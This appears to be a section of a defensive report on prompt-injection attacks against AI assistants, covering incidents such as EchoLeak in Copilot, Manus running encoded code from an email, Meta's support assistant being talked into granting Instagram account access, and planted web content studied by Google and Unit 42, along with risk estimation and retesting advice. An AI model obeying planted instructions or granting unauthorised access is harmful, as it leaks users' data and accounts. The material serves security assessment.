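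**EchoLeak** affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. A single crafted email could make it leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says no attacker obtained customer data this way.

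Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack that got past several protections in sequence, including Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions and its removal of suspicious links. Testing each protection separately could have missed the combined attack, as with CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent.

We know of no public outside review of Copilot from before January 2025 that covered this route. A review of harmful chatbot answers would have missed it. To find it, an assessor would have had to plant an email, put confidential test data within Copilot's reach and check whether any of it left the company. Assessors had good reason to include such a test. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

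Manus had a flaw that a researcher could trigger through a connected Gmail account. As TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* explains, researchers at Salt Labs first sent Manus an email with hidden instructions, which it flagged as malicious. They then disguised harmless test code in an unusual encoding. While decoding the text, Manus ran the code on its server and warned the user only afterwards, too late to stop the attack. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. Press coverage had appeared by early October 2026.

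Outsiders had examined Manus before. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed that planted text could make Manus expose its internal development server to the internet. AIRQ's profile, online by August 2026, also listed email among the ways text can reach Manus and cited earlier attacks that needed no click. The profile therefore covered the general weakness, and its very low defence score was a fair warning. But it was a review of documents, and only testing could have revealed that one particular encoding would run as code.

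**Meta's support assistant** is the only one of the three cases in which criminals rather than researchers reportedly succeeded. According to Petersen's article for the Swiss university EPFL, Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had used simple social engineering to get the assistant to grant unauthorised access to Instagram accounts. They needed no malicious code. The article mentions neither a fix nor an earlier outside review, so the case can't show that a review failed.

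Many standard tests would have missed this flaw. A support assistant is supposed to restore access for an account's owner, so a test that checks for forbidden content would not flag the conversation. A test that plants text in web pages or emails would not include this kind of attack. To find the flaw, the assessor would need two test accounts, a tester who pretends to own the wrong one, and a check on who ends up with access. It would also help to find out whether ordinary code verifies ownership or the decision is left to the model.

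Such a test should also allow long conversations. Petersen describes STING, an automated attacker from EPFL that splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. Across 176 scenarios, its attacks succeeded more often than single requests, and about twice as often against some models. STING tests whether a user can get an agent to help with crime, which isn't quite what happened at Meta, but a gradual approach could plausibly work for account theft too.

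An early audit can catch this kind of problem if its scope is right. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the security firm's prelaunch review of Perplexity's Comet browser. In one attack, planted web content led the browser's agent to open Gmail, collect the user's emails and send them to an address the attacker controlled. Perplexity's security lead says the review helped the company close such gaps before launch. Trail of Bits followed the attack from the planted page to the stolen data, and an assessor would have needed to do the same to find EchoLeak.

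A successful attack in a laboratory doesn't establish a rate either. In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* described an attack chain that began with an email and ended with the takeover of accounts on several platforms. The month before, Anthropic had reported no losses in 129 browser scenarios, but for a different product, Cowork with auto mode. The two findings are compatible, and a buyer of either product would want to know whether anyone had tried Zenity's chain on it.

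### Planted instructions on the live web

Neelou and colleagues found that confirmed compromises of agents mostly came through the software supply chain, via components such as malicious add-ons, packages and connectors. Examples of planted text making an agent do something harmful came largely from laboratories. Several companies have searched the web for such text, which gives some idea of how common it is on web pages, but not in a shop's inbox.

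Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, for known prompt-injection phrases. Gemini classified the intent of each match, and people checked the results. A simple search mostly turned up research papers and articles about prompt injection. Among the real attempts, Google found pranks, instructions to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finishes loading. It found few attempts to steal data. It also found some commands to delete a user's files, but considered them unlikely to work.

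The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It is also unclear whether the 32% is adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

Google concludes that attackers are still experimenting and that their attacks are unsophisticated. The method probably contributes to that impression, because searching for familiar phrases misses polite, well-disguised instructions. The archive also leaves out most social media and all email.

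Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring data. It reported that attackers are already "actively" using the technique as a weapon. One of its examples is a page that tells agents to send $5,000 to an attacker's account. Another, which it reported in December 2025, is a page that sells glasses with a fake discount and contains 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker.

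The most common aim in Unit 42's data was making an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wants, because it can rarely see whether an attack worked. A web page with one hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", even if no agent has ever followed it. The percentages are also rough, since Unit 42's text gives 9.5% for attempts to get past AI content moderation, while its chart gives 5.5%.

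The two companies seem to have found similar material and described it differently. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against malicious web pages, and Google sells AI systems that read web pages, so each has a commercial interest in how it described the material. Neither measured how many agents read the planted text or followed it.

Other firms have found attacks with clearer criminal aims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten examples found by Forcepoint, including attempts to commit fraud and steal access keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their pages in search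 results so that agents would be more likely to find them. These cases are good evidence that criminals are attempting prompt injection, but they don't show how often it happens.

The shop can estimate its own N more directly. Suppose it gets 100,000 emails a year and inspects a random 1,000, including any text hidden from human readers. If it finds no planted instructions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 300 hostile emails a year, with 95% confidence. At a success rate of 0.2%, 300 hostile emails would on average produce 0.6 hijacks and cost at most 120 euros in capped refunds. The chance of at least one hijack would still be 45%, which is far too high if one is enough to copy every customer's record. The estimate also describes the past year, and a single determined attacker could invalidate it in an afternoon.

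### Why results age and when to test again

A test result applies to one system and one set of attacks, and both change. An old result can be too pessimistic because newer models may resist attacks that used to work almost every time, as later Claude models did with the attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest. It becomes too optimistic when attackers find a new technique or the shop gives its assistant a new tool. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve indirect injection once and then stop working on it.

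AIRQ recommends a quarterly audit, the same interval as AIUC-1's outside tests, and a new assessment at every major release or change in an agent's tools. The steps the shop has to take after a change depend on which part of the expected-harm calculation the change affects.

| What happened | What it may change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, reasoning setting or harness | p | Repeat the fixed attacks and run a new adaptive test |
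| A change to the system prompt or a filter | p | Repeat the attacks and the ordinary customer tasks |
| A new tool or data source | p and h | Attack the new route and work out the worst possible result |
| A higher refund limit | h, and N if criminals hear of it | Recalculate the loss and test for repeated refunds |
| A new attack technique or an incident in a similar product | p | Try the technique on a copy of the assistant |
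| A sudden rise in suspicious emails | N | Search the logs for successes and recalculate the loss |
| A security fix | p or h | Repeat the original attack, then try variations on it |

Some of these changes happen without the shop's knowledge, because the model's provider can update its service at any time. A small automatic check each week can help detect them. Suppose the check runs 100 varied test emails through a copy of the assistant. If an update raises the attack success rate from 0.2% to 2%, the next check has about an 87% chance of producing at least one successful attack, assuming the emails succeed independently. At the old rate, the chance is about 18%, so a single successful attack warrants a closer look rather than an immediate shutdown.

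The weekly emails can reveal a change in the assistant, but attackers may have switched to techniques the emails don't contain. The shop therefore needs somebody to follow published incidents and add new attacks to the set, while keeping the old ones so that it can compare results over time.
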